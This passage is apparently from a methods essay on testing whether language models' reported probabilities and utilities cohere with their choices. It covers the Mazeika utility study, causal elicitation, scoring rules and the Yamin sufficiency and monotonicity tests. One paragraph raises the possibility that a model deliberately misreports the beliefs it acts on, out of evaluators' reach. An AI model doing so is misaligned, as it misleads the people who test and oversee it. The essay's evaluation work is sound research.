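If the models did see the percentages, a high loss in the control would show that they disregarded what the prompt told them about Bob's chances. They might have had good reason to disbelieve it, but the result would only weakly support the claim that they value means for what they lead to.

### Why the loss falls with scale

Larger models may have a lower loss because their beliefs are closer to the researchers'. This explanation is especially plausible here because the measure of scale is a test of knowledge. A model that answers more exam questions correctly probably also knows more about careers, and so is more likely to agree with an educated researcher about them.

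Suppose three models of increasing size are all perfectly coherent. The smallest believes that Bob has a 50% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The middle one believes the chances are 60% and 30%, and the largest believes they are 70% and 20%. Their losses are 0.12, 0.06 and 0. The loss falls steadily with scale, even though all three models are equally good at connecting means to ends.

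The unrealistic condition is a partial check on this explanation. With the probabilities swapped, the same three models would have losses of 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30, so the loss should rise clearly with scale. The researchers found almost no rise, so changing beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. We can't say much more without knowing how unrealistic the replacement probabilities were.

Falling noise could explain why the loss in the unrealistic condition stayed roughly level. Random error in a model's utilities adds to the misfit under any set of probabilities, so the loss should shrink in both conditions as models become less noisy. In the unrealistic condition, this would offset the rise we'd expect from better beliefs. Other results in the study support this idea. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes form a cycle, in which the model prefers x to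 y, y to z, and z to x. Fitted utilities correctly predict 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random.

Better coherence between means and ends would produce the same pattern as better beliefs. If small models ignored the consequences of the starting states and large ones considered them, the loss would fall as models get larger under realistic probabilities and rise under swapped ones. The published trend is compatible with all three changes happening together, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

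Even so, the case for the most capable models is stronger than the case for the trend. Disagreement with the assumed probabilities raises a coherent model's loss, but it can't easily give an incoherent model a low loss. To get a low loss across all 20 scenarios, a model has to place 40 utilities near particular points on its own scale, in separate prompts that don't include its earlier answers. A consistent preference for pleasant descriptions might achieve this, but random answers would not. The high losses of weaker models are much harder to interpret, because ignorance, noise and incoherence all produce them. Later studies have also raised doubts about whether preferences fitted in this way are stable or motivate effort, which is a separate question from whether they are coherent.

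The most direct way to settle the question would be to ask each model for its own two probabilities in every scenario and refit the value function with them. If the loss still fell with scale, better agreement with the researchers could not explain the drop.

One check requires no information about a model's beliefs. A weighted average of two rewards lies between them whatever the probabilities, so a coherent model should value each starting state somewhere between promotion and burnout. A model that reliably prefers "Bob works hard to get a promotion" to "Bob is promoted with a higher salary" breaks this rule, and no estimate of Bob's chances can explain why. The model might still value hard work for its own sake or be considering a third outcome. This check is much less sensitive than the full test, since every model in the table passes it.

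### The lottery tests

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. In their "standard lotteries", the prompt states the probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". The average gap between a lottery's utility to the model and its expected utility falls with scale, with a correlation of −87.4%.

This is the study's best evidence that capable models combine probabilities and utilities in roughly the way the formula requires. A model has much less reason to doubt the stated odds of a lottery than those in a scenario about Bob's career. The result also supports the Markov-process test's assumption that the gaps between utilities, which the researchers infer from how often a model picks one outcome over another, also govern the model's attitude to risk. This need not be true. If the two were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect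 the utility of a lottery to fall at the right point between those of its prizes, or the utility of Bob's hard work to fall 70% of the way from burnout to promotion. But a lottery involves no action that brings about an end, so success here doesn't establish that a model values means correctly.

In implicit lotteries, the prompt doesn't give the probabilities. One example from Mazeika and colleagues' preprint is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". Its utility should roughly equal the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The gap between the two again shrinks with scale, though less strongly (correlation of −67.6%). The researchers take this to mean that models factor the likelihood of underlying events into their preferences.

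Here we face the same difficulty as with Bob. The description of the experiment explains that the model has to infer the likelihoods, but not which likelihoods the researchers used to calculate the values they compared with the model's. Suppose only two Democrats could win, and a model values their victories at 0.9 and 0.3. A researcher who considers them equally likely expects the model to value a Democratic win at 0.6. A model that gives the second candidate an 80% chance will coherently value it at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the researcher will record an error of 0.18. Larger models tend to know more about politics, so their beliefs may well be closer to the researcher's, and this alone would make the error fall with scale.

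Fitting the likelihoods to the model's answers wouldn't work well either, because any utility between 0.3 and 0.9 would then fit perfectly. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the model in a separate prompt how likely each candidate is.

### Choosing an action or preferring the news

The prompt's wording also affects what the test measures. It asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. A model that takes this literally will compare everything it can infer from each option, so it will value "Bob works hard to get a promotion" as news about the world, rather than as something Bob or anyone else might decide to do.

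The fact that Bob is working for a promotion suggests that he is ambitious and that his company has one to offer. Suppose a model believes that effort makes no difference, that managers promote whoever works in a growing department, and that people in growing departments are the ones who work hard. It might then give Bob a 70% chance of promotion if told that he works hard and a 20% chance if told that he doesn't, while believing that making him work harder wouldn't improve his chances. This model gets a perfect score on the Markov process even though it believes that effort has no effect. The process can't reveal the problem because its transition probabilities don't distinguish what a state causes from what it is evidence of.

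The value of a piece of news also depends on what the model already assumed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their prompts don't specify a common starting point, so a model that already believes cancer has been cured may place little value on the news that it has been. They found little distortion from this in practice and raise it mainly as a problem for comparing utilities between models, but a trend across models depends on such comparisons.

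The most prominent dispute about the wording concerns another experiment in the same study, which estimated how models trade off lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics objected that the model might be responding to what a rescue implies about the country where it happens. The lead author replied that the team had chosen the news-like wording so that models would evaluate whole states of the world against an assumed baseline. The team had also first run the questions about people saved from terminal illness without the words "who would otherwise die", then added them to check that beliefs about national healthcare quality weren't driving the answers. Adding the words changed the utilities little.

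The phrase is a sensible precaution because, without it, a model might assume that patients in a country with good hospitals would have survived anyway, and so value their rescue less. Stipulating that they would have died gives the rescue the same effect in every country. The news still implies other things, such as how common the illness is in each country, but this probably matters little here because terminal illness exists everywhere. It would matter for malaria, because a case in the United States might suggest an outbreak. The scenario about Bob has no comparable phrase specifying what would happen otherwise.

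An independent researcher also rewrote the options so that each one stated what happened to both groups of patients, and GPT-4o's preferences between countries became much weaker. The two versions describe different states of the world, so a coherent model could answer them differently, but the result shows how much can depend on what the prompt leaves unstated. A tester interested in means should ask which action someone ought to take and state what will happen if they don't take it.

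The *AI Values Dashboard*, a newer project from the same institute, the Center for AI Safety, ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of its questions clearly asks for a decision, namely which of two people the model would work for and support if it could choose only one. Another asks whose growing influence the model would welcome more, which is still about how it would receive news rather than what it would do. The dashboard's published method covers only these rankings and has no lottery or means-ends test, so it doesn't extend the instrumentality results beyond the older models in the original study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

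## Asking a model what it believes an action will do

To measure how much effect a model believes an action has, a tester needs the model's estimates of both P(end | do action) and P(end | do alternative). A model that gives malaria a 60% chance of becoming rarer under a bed-net programme may believe the programme is very effective or useless, depending on the chance it gives without the programme.

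### Writing the question

The tester has to specify the action, the alternative, the outcome, the population and the time horizon. This wording does almost none of that:

> How likely is malaria to become rarer if there is a bed-net programme?

The model has to guess the size of the programme, where it takes place, how large a fall in malaria counts, and by when. It may also take the existence of a programme as a clue that malaria is bad there. And the tester gets no figure for what would happen without the programme. A repaired version describes the place once and then poses two questions:

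> A rural district has 500,000 residents. Malaria is common there, and a third of households own a bed net.
>
> (1) Suppose the health ministry gives every household free insecticide-treated nets in January 2027, regardless of how bad malaria is in the district at the time. What is the probability that the district has at least 20% fewer malaria cases in 2036 than in 2026?
>
> (2) Suppose instead that the ministry gives out no free nets and keeps its other services as they are, regardless of how bad malaria is at the time. What is the probability that the district has at least 20% fewer malaria cases in 2036 than in 2026?

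The phrase "regardless of" indicates that someone imposes the action, so the model can't infer anything about the district from the action. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used the same technique in questions about how technicians charge batteries.

The tester should use the same description when measuring the model's preferences. If the preference question is about malaria becoming "rarer" and the belief question is about 20% fewer cases, the two may concern different outcomes. Even one added sentence can change a model's estimate. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) added a favourable or unfavourable sentence to scenarios, such as whether a startup's founder had industry experience. The choice of sentence moved the average estimate by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for a Claude Sonnet model. Much of that movement is reasonable, since experience is relevant evidence, but such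 a detail has to appear in both prompts or in neither.

### Observing an action and taking it

Suppose a model has the following beliefs about 1,000 patients. Half are severely ill, and doctors give a certain drug mostly to them.

| | Take the drug | Of these, recover | Don't take it | Of these, recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
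| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 340 (68%) |

The drug helps both groups, but most patients who take it were severely ill to begin with, so they recover less often than patients who don't take it. P(recovery | drug) is 0.58 and P(recovery | no drug) is 0.68.

To work out what would happen if a doctor gave the drug to a patient chosen at random, we keep the mix of patients at half severe and half mild:

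P(recovery | do drug) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

P(recovery | do no drug) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50

This calculation, called the *back-door adjustment*, weights each group by its share of all patients instead of its share of those who took the drug. It gives the right answer if severity is the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, and if the drug doesn't change how ill patients were at the start.

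The believed effect is therefore +0.20, but a tester who asks "How likely is a patient who takes this drug to recover?", and the same about a patient who doesn't, will get −0.10. Suppose recovery is worth 10 units to the model and the drug's side effects are worth −1. Giving the drug then has a net value of 0.20 × 10 − 1 = +1, so the model should favour it. Using −0.10 instead, the tester would calculate −0.10 × 10 − 1 = −2 and expect the model to reject the drug. The tester would then mark a coherent model as inconsistent for recommending the drug, and pass a model that rejected it despite believing it would help enough to outweigh the side effects.

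Current models usually distinguish the two questions when the prompt contains all the data. Potash gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, tables of battery test results in which technicians had chosen the charging method. In one table, 59.8% of slowly charged batteries kept their capacity, but only 52.6% would if someone imposed slow charging on all the batteries. Across five tables with two charging methods each, 68 of the 70 answers matched the adjustment calculated from the model's own answers to other questions. The two exceptions were for the same table, where DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735 instead of the correct 0.605, and GLM 5.3 answered 0.375 instead of 0.275. Both models gave the observed rate, although each had correctly given every component of the calculation when asked for it separately.

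These prompts also told the models that the production line was the only factor that affected both the charging method and the result. Nobody can give a model that information about bed nets, so it has to come up with possible common causes itself. A tester can include control items for which the observed and imposed answers should be opposite, as in the drug example. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes CausalT5K, a benchmark in which the correlational answer to every case is deliberately wrong.

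### Choosing a format

Separate contexts for the belief and the choice keep either answer from influencing the other. A single context makes the model more likely to interpret the scenario the same way both times, and it resembles ordinary use, where a model often estimates and then recommends. But a model that has just written "60%" and "30%" may pick the programme simply to match those estimates, so separate contexts are the better default for a test of coherence. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, went further and measured beliefs in prompts that contained the evidence but no actions or payoffs. A causal question has to mention the actions, but it can leave out their costs and any request to choose.

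It is less clear whether to ask the two belief questions in one prompt. Models tend to give more consistent answers to related questions when they answer them together. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models about statements such as "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club", which can't be more probable than "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck". In GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined statement scored 2.3 to 3.4 points higher relative to its less likely part when Jhang asked about each statement in a separate call instead of together. A joint prompt seems preferable for the belief questions, because the model can then fill in missing details the same way for both actions, but seeing the two options side by side may suggest that their effects should differ. Asking separately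 on some of the items would show how much the pairing matters.

A number is the most useful answer, since the tester has to compare the believed effect with a break-even point. A comparison ("Is malaria more likely to become rarer with the programme or without it?") is easier to answer and doesn't depend on how a model uses the percentage scale, but it gives only the direction of the effect, which is enough only if the two actions have equal direct value. Ranges show how firm a belief is, but separate ranges for the two actions can overstate the model's uncertainty about the effect. Suppose a model gives malaria a 40–70% chance of becoming rarer with the programme and a 20–50% chance without it. Subtracting the extremes puts the effect anywhere from −10 to +50 points, yet the model may be sure that the programme adds 20 points and unsure only about the general trend in malaria, so the tester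 should ask for a range for the difference itself.

More elaborate formats have not reliably helped. Jhang also compared asking for a single number with asking for five estimates, which the model had to weight by their likelihood. In one task, models learned that an event had happened and then gave its probability, which should have been close to 100%. The five-estimate format increased the error by about 10 points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

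Another option is to have the model simulate the scenario many times and count the outcomes, but the counts can be very inaccurate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o simulated a fair coin in 200 separate calls, one side came up about 97% of the time. When the model instead stated the probabilities and a separate program made the draws, the results were within 2 percentage points of an even split.

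Repeated samples reduce random error. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of five answers has a standard error of about 3. A believed effect of 12 points is then hard to distinguish from a break-even point of 10. The same arithmetic shows how far a later answer may drift for no reason. For a reference belief averaged over five samples, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues calculate the expected gap to one new answer as

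√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the new answer and σ₂ that of a single reference answer. If both are 5 points, the expected gap is 4.4 points even though the belief hasn't changed.

Repeating a question can't detect errors that recur every time. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original version of this well-known puzzle and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. A tester should therefore write new items and ask each question in several wordings.

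Reasoning helps when the prompt contains figures that the model has to combine, but Potash found that when several wordings of a question drew different amounts of reasoning, longer reasoning did not change how coherent the answers were. For a means-ends test, it matters more that the reasoning setting is the same for beliefs and choices, because a probability that a model reaches after a page of reasoning may differ from whatever guided a one-letter choice.

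Finally, the tester should ask about side effects in the same two-part form. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that local net sellers will go out of business if the programme hands out free nets, and a 10% chance that they will without it. If the model values that outcome at −5, the side effect lowers the programme's total by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5. The tester should first have the model list possible consequences in a separate prompt, because the tester may not think of the one that affects the model's choice.

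### Scoring rules and promised rewards

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported probability once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* uses the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the report and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q. The penalty they expect from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

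The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when p = q. Reporting one's real belief therefore minimizes the expected penalty, which makes the rule *proper*. With a belief of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.33 for an exaggerated report of 0.9. The plain distance between p and x is not a proper rule, because someone with a belief of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for an honest report and only 0.40 for a report of 1.

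The Brier score also gives a reason to care about coherence. *Are language models rational?* (2024) applies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to language models. Joyce proved that for any probabilities that break the axioms, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to malaria becoming rarer and 0.5 to it not becoming rarer. Its total penalty is 0.34 if malaria becomes rarer and 0.74 if it doesn't. Replacing the two numbers with 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the penalties to 0.32 and 0.72.

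Experimenters can pay people according to a proper scoring rule. They can promise a model points instead, but the doubts that Yamin and colleagues raised about incentives for models still apply, since the model may not want the points or expect to receive them. With causal questions, at most one of the model's two probabilities can ever be scored, because the ministry will either hand out nets or not. The promise also adds text to the prompt, which can change the answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) added remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to forecasting questions, and some of them made the model's probabilities about ten times as incoherent.

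Scoring rules are still useful for evaluating reports afterwards. Randomised trials are well suited to this because chance decides who receives the treatment, so the outcome rate in each group estimates a "do" probability directly. The trial's results must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may have been trained on them.

### Do the reports obey the rules of probability?

The simplest check is to ask for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven models this way on up to 400 uncertain claims about subjects such as history and science. Even after they averaged five answers per question, the sum was off by more than 10 points for 53% to 94% of claims, depending on the model. GPT-4o's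 sum was off by that much for 59% of claims, and for 56% when it was told to think step by step. When a claim was made more specific, GPT-4o lowered its probability in only 66% of cases, but Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and models that round their answers will produce many ties.

Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 later models how likely success and failure were in 60 everyday scenarios. For 14 of the models, the two percentages added up to more than 100 on average, by as much as 16.6 points. The average sum was 5.1 points below 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 points below for Sonnet 4.6. The error disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100 as optimism. But the sum stays the same if we swap the answers for success and failure, so it can't by itself show that a model favours good outcomes. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, put both success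 and failure above 50% on average. A simpler description is that most of these models overestimate the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions.

This kind of error changes a believed effect very little. If a model adds 8 points to any outcome named in the question, it adds them both with and without the programme, so subtracting one answer from the other removes them. The tester can also ask how likely malaria is to become rarer and how likely it is not to, subtract the second answer from 100, and average the result with the first answer.

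Answers that drift towards 50% are more of a problem. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models made errors similar to people's when judging combinations of weather or political events. One explanation they discuss is that the reported probability mixes a coherent underlying probability, θ, with a prior centred on one half:

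average report = [N ÷ (N + 2β)] × θ + β ÷ (N + 2β)

N is the number of mental samples drawn from the underlying probability, and β is the strength of the prior. If N is 8 and β is 1, underlying probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 become reports of 0.58 and 0.34. The believed effect shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24, which could move an action below its break-even point. A rival account based on random noise fits Zhu and Griffiths's data about as well, so a tester can't confidently use this formula to correct the reports.

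Newer models differ widely in how coherent their probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related events in the next day's stock returns, each in a separate call. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Their measure of incoherence is equivalent to the smallest amount by which every probability must be allowed to move to make a set of answers coherent. The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the best model, and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of questions, so averaging barely helped, but asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence.

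Potash used a check that a tester can adapt to causal beliefs. Suppose the ministry hands out the nets, and a model gives a 70% chance that most households will use them. It puts the chance of malaria becoming rarer at 75% if they do and 30% if they don't. When asked directly how likely the programme is to make malaria rarer, it should then answer 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.615. On questions with the same structure but different subjects, such as unreliable news sources and faulty pumps, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated values by 1.5 points on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest errors, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

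Potash also separated noise from lasting incoherence by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average errors, but GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's error persisted. Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's error far more than Gemini's.

Models' reported probabilities don't always follow the strength of the evidence, a weakness especially relevant to means and ends. Cho and Koshiyama gave models series of scenarios with progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome, and checked whether the probability kept moving in the right direction. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, failed this check in 27% to 47% of cases, even though they broke the rule about combined statements at most 10% of the time. For the net programme, a tester could ask about giving nets to 25%,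 50%, 75% and all of the households. If the reported chance of success falls as coverage rises, and the model can't point to a drawback of wider coverage, its stated belief about the full programme's effect is too unreliable to show that the model is incoherent.

### Are the reports accurate?

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Brier scores reflect calibration, but they also depend on how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, the 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than coherence did.

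High scores on causal-reasoning benchmarks are weak evidence that a model has accurate causal beliefs. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested models on nearly 10,000 yes-or-no questions from CLadder, a program that generates causal puzzles with stated probabilities. The table gives accuracy on three types of question. The last row shows the accuracy of a simple classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained on surface features, such as which of the first two probabilities is larger.

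| | Effect of an action | Which factors to adjust for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 97.4% | 94.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 99.1% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Surface-feature classifier | 96.8% | 62.2% | 90.4% |

The model scores very well on questions about interventions, but so does a classifier with no causal knowledge. Removing the description of the causal structure, which is needed to justify an answer, lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from public copies. Some models may also have guessed answers from the subject of the story. Potash's battery tables are better evidence that models distinguish observing from doing, because the correct number differs between the two. However, five tables is a very small sample.

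Beliefs about the real world also require facts that puzzles don't supply. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it covered lacked reliable knowledge of how characteristics such as disease risk are distributed in real populations. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared models' predictions with the results of two field experiments that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Without data from a pilot study, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in sign and size. The models were standing in for individual participants, so asking them directly for each group's vaccination rate might have produced better answers.

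Such errors don't invalidate a means-ends test, since a coherent model can hold false beliefs. But the test has a problem if the same model predicts that a programme will help under one wording and do harm under another. The tester then has no stable belief about the programme's effect to compare with the model's choice. The tester should report the item as unresolved instead of averaging the two answers, which would make the model appear to believe that the programme does nothing.

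## Testing whether reported beliefs guide choices

A tester can use a reported belief to explain a mismatch only if the model's choice depended on that belief. The model that turned down the net programme put its effect at only 0.05. The rejection is coherent on that belief, so the tester doesn't count it as an inconsistency. But if the model chooses as though the nets had an effect of 0.30, the tester has excused a real failure. Conversely, a model that reports 0.30 but acts on 0.05 looks incoherent even though the only problem is its report.

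In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues develop two tests of whether a model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its choices. Neither test requires knowing what the model wants. One reason they give to expect a mismatch is that fine-tuning may teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

### The kind of agent the tests assume

Both tests start from an idealised agent called a *perturbed utility maximiser*, which tends to do what its beliefs and preferences recommend but doesn't always. It sets the chance of taking each action so as to make

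expected utility − penalty

as large as possible, where the penalty depends only on the chances themselves. Without a penalty, the agent would always take the best action. Different penalties describe different kinds of imperfection. One that falls as choices become more evenly spread gives the logit formula. Another grows as the agent departs from a default policy, much as developers often penalise a model in post-training for drifting from its starting behaviour. The definition also covers agents whose utilities contain random errors, and cautious agents that plan for the worst case.

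Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a tester has to assume some standard of this sort, and Wilder reaches the same conclusion in *do llms have beliefs*.

### Do choices contain information that the report leaves out?

If a perturbed utility maximiser believes that a patient has a 40% chance of heart disease, the details in the patient's file affect its choice only through that 40%. The *sufficiency* test therefore checks that, among patients with the same reported probability, those the model diagnoses are no more likely to be ill than those it clears.

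Suppose a model reports a 40% chance of illness for each of 200 patients. It diagnoses 100 of them, of whom 60 are ill, and clears the other 100, of whom 20 are ill. The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients are ill, but they fail the test. The patients the model diagnosed were ill more often than those it cleared, so its choices must have drawn on information missing from its reports.

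We can measure the size of such a failure by predicting who is ill, first without knowing the model's choice and then knowing it. Predicting a 0.4 probability of illness for every patient gives a mean squared error of 0.24. Predicting 0.6 for the patients the model diagnosed and 0.2 for those it cleared gives 0.20, which is 17% lower.

The test doesn't require accurate reports. If 60% of both groups were ill, a model that reported 40% for both would be badly calibrated but would still pass. Yamin and colleagues also show that the condition holds for agents with the risk aversion that prospect theory describes, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. This kind of risk aversion therefore can't explain a failure.

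However, a model can pass without using its belief. If it chooses at random, or always chooses the same option, its choices contain no information about who is ill. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that did something like always choosing the same option. They kept answering questions even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, although their confidence reports were informative. They would have lost much less if they had used those reports to decide when to abstain.

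### Do choices move with the report?

The *monotonicity* test checks for this kind of indifference to the report. As the reported probability of illness rises, a model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. If the only options are to diagnose or clear the patient, this means the share of diagnoses shouldn't fall.

A third option complicates matters, because a model might sensibly defer most often when the probability is near 50%. For each action a, let dₐ be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. Let qₐ(p) be how often the model takes that action when it reports probability p. The condition is that for any two reported probabilities with p < p′,

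Σₐ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) × dₐ

For a perturbed utility maximiser, the sum has to rise whenever the choice shares differ. The table uses invented shares and sets d to 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for clearing.

| Reported probability | Diagnose | Defer | Clear | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.550 |
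| 0.7 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0.925 |

Deferrals rise and then fall, but the weighted sum rises at every step, so these choices pass.

The tester doesn't know the model's values of d, so Yamin and colleagues search for the values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest step in the weighted sum as large as possible. They call the size of that step the margin. In the table, the smallest step is 0.15, and lowering the value for deferring to 0.44 increases it to 0.16. A positive margin means some set of preferences makes the sum rise at every step where the choices change, while a negative margin means the sum falls somewhere whatever the preferences are. If a model with only two options diagnoses 10%, 40% and then 30% of patients as its reported probability rises, no values of d make the sum rise throughout.

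### What the two tests can establish

Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can test only sufficiency and monotonicity. Suppose a model's answers meet both conditions. By a theorem of Tyrrell Rockafellar, monotonicity guarantees that the observed choice shares are optimal under some penalty. We can then imagine an agent that really believes the reported probabilities and chooses with those shares. Because of sufficiency, the model's choices are related to who is ill only through its reports, so the imaginary agent produces each combination of report, choice and illness as often as the model does. Nobody could use these data to tell the two apart without also assuming something about the model's utilities.

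Passing either test therefore doesn't show that a model reports the same probabilities it acts on. If a model always reports half the probability it acts on, its reports still differ between the same cases and keep the same order, so the halving can't make it fail either test. But the halving would make a means-ends test unreliable. Suppose the model acts on a believed effect of 0.30, values the end at 10 and gives the programme's drawbacks a value of −2. Accepting the programme is then worth 0.30 × 10 − 2 = +1, so accepting is coherent. A tester who uses the reported effect of 0.15 gets −0.5 and wrongly marks the acceptance as a failure.

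The model might be misreporting its beliefs innocently or on purpose. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. A tester can check the scale of the reports by stating the stakes and finding the point at which the model's choice changes, and might look for a concealed belief in the model's internal activations.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the belief caused the choice. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their reported confidence predicted commitment better than correctness. A report can therefore match a choice because it expresses the model's readiness to make that choice, rather than a separate estimate that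 the choice depends on.

### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four medical tasks. Two used real data, from electrocardiogram records for structural heart disease and a US telephone survey for diabetes. The other two used probability networks that a paediatric expert had built for fever and for possible colic in crying infants. The researchers sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated the questions five times. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, giving 16 combinations of model and task.

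All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, meaning that the model's choices contained some information about the patient's condition that its reported probability didn't. The table shows how much knowing the choice reduced the error in predicting who was ill, and the monotonicity margin, both averaged over the four tasks.

| | Reduction in prediction error | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
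| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, and in half of the combinations the reduction in error wasn't clearly above zero. But even an average reduction of 5% can reflect differences that matter in a means-ends test. In the invented group of 200 patients, a 5% reduction would mean that 51% of the diagnosed patients and 29% of the cleared patients were ill, although the model reported a 40% chance of illness for every patient. A break-even point could easily fall between 29% and 51%. The reduction also varied widely between tasks. On heart disease, knowing DeepSeek-R1's choice reduced the error by 22%.

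The researchers recalibrated the reports to match the observed frequencies of illness while keeping their order, but every combination still failed. This isn't surprising, because sufficiency depends on how much information the reports contain, not on whether the numbers are right. The measured failure grew in most combinations, possibly because recalibration gives some neighbouring reports the same value and so discards information.

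Noise in the reports could explain part of the failure. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a model with a steady belief of 0.5 might report 0.4 one time and 0.6 another. If its choices follow the steady belief, they will contain information that a single report doesn't. A tester should therefore average several reports before concluding that the model acts on something else. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead inferred a single underlying belief from 16 answers per case, and found sufficiency failures below 5% on average for highly capable models.

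The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 combinations had a margin clearly above zero, six had margins compatible with zero, and one, Llama-4 Scout on the fever task, violated the condition with a margin of −0.011. All four models had margins compatible with zero on the diabetes task, so the evidence that their reports guided their choices is weakest there.

A large margin doesn't make up for a failure of sufficiency. Llama-4 Scout had the largest margin on the crying task (0.266), and its choices there also had the strongest remaining connection with the true diagnosis. The choices followed the model's reports closely, but the reports left out a lot of the information the choices reflected.

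The design is limited as a test of means-ends reasoning. In the decision prompt, the model had to say whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and which answer it would give if it had to choose. This is close to asking for the probability again in yes-or-no form. Because the prompt mentioned no treatment, cost or benefit, a model could pass by giving consistent verbal judgements and still ignore them when choosing what to do.

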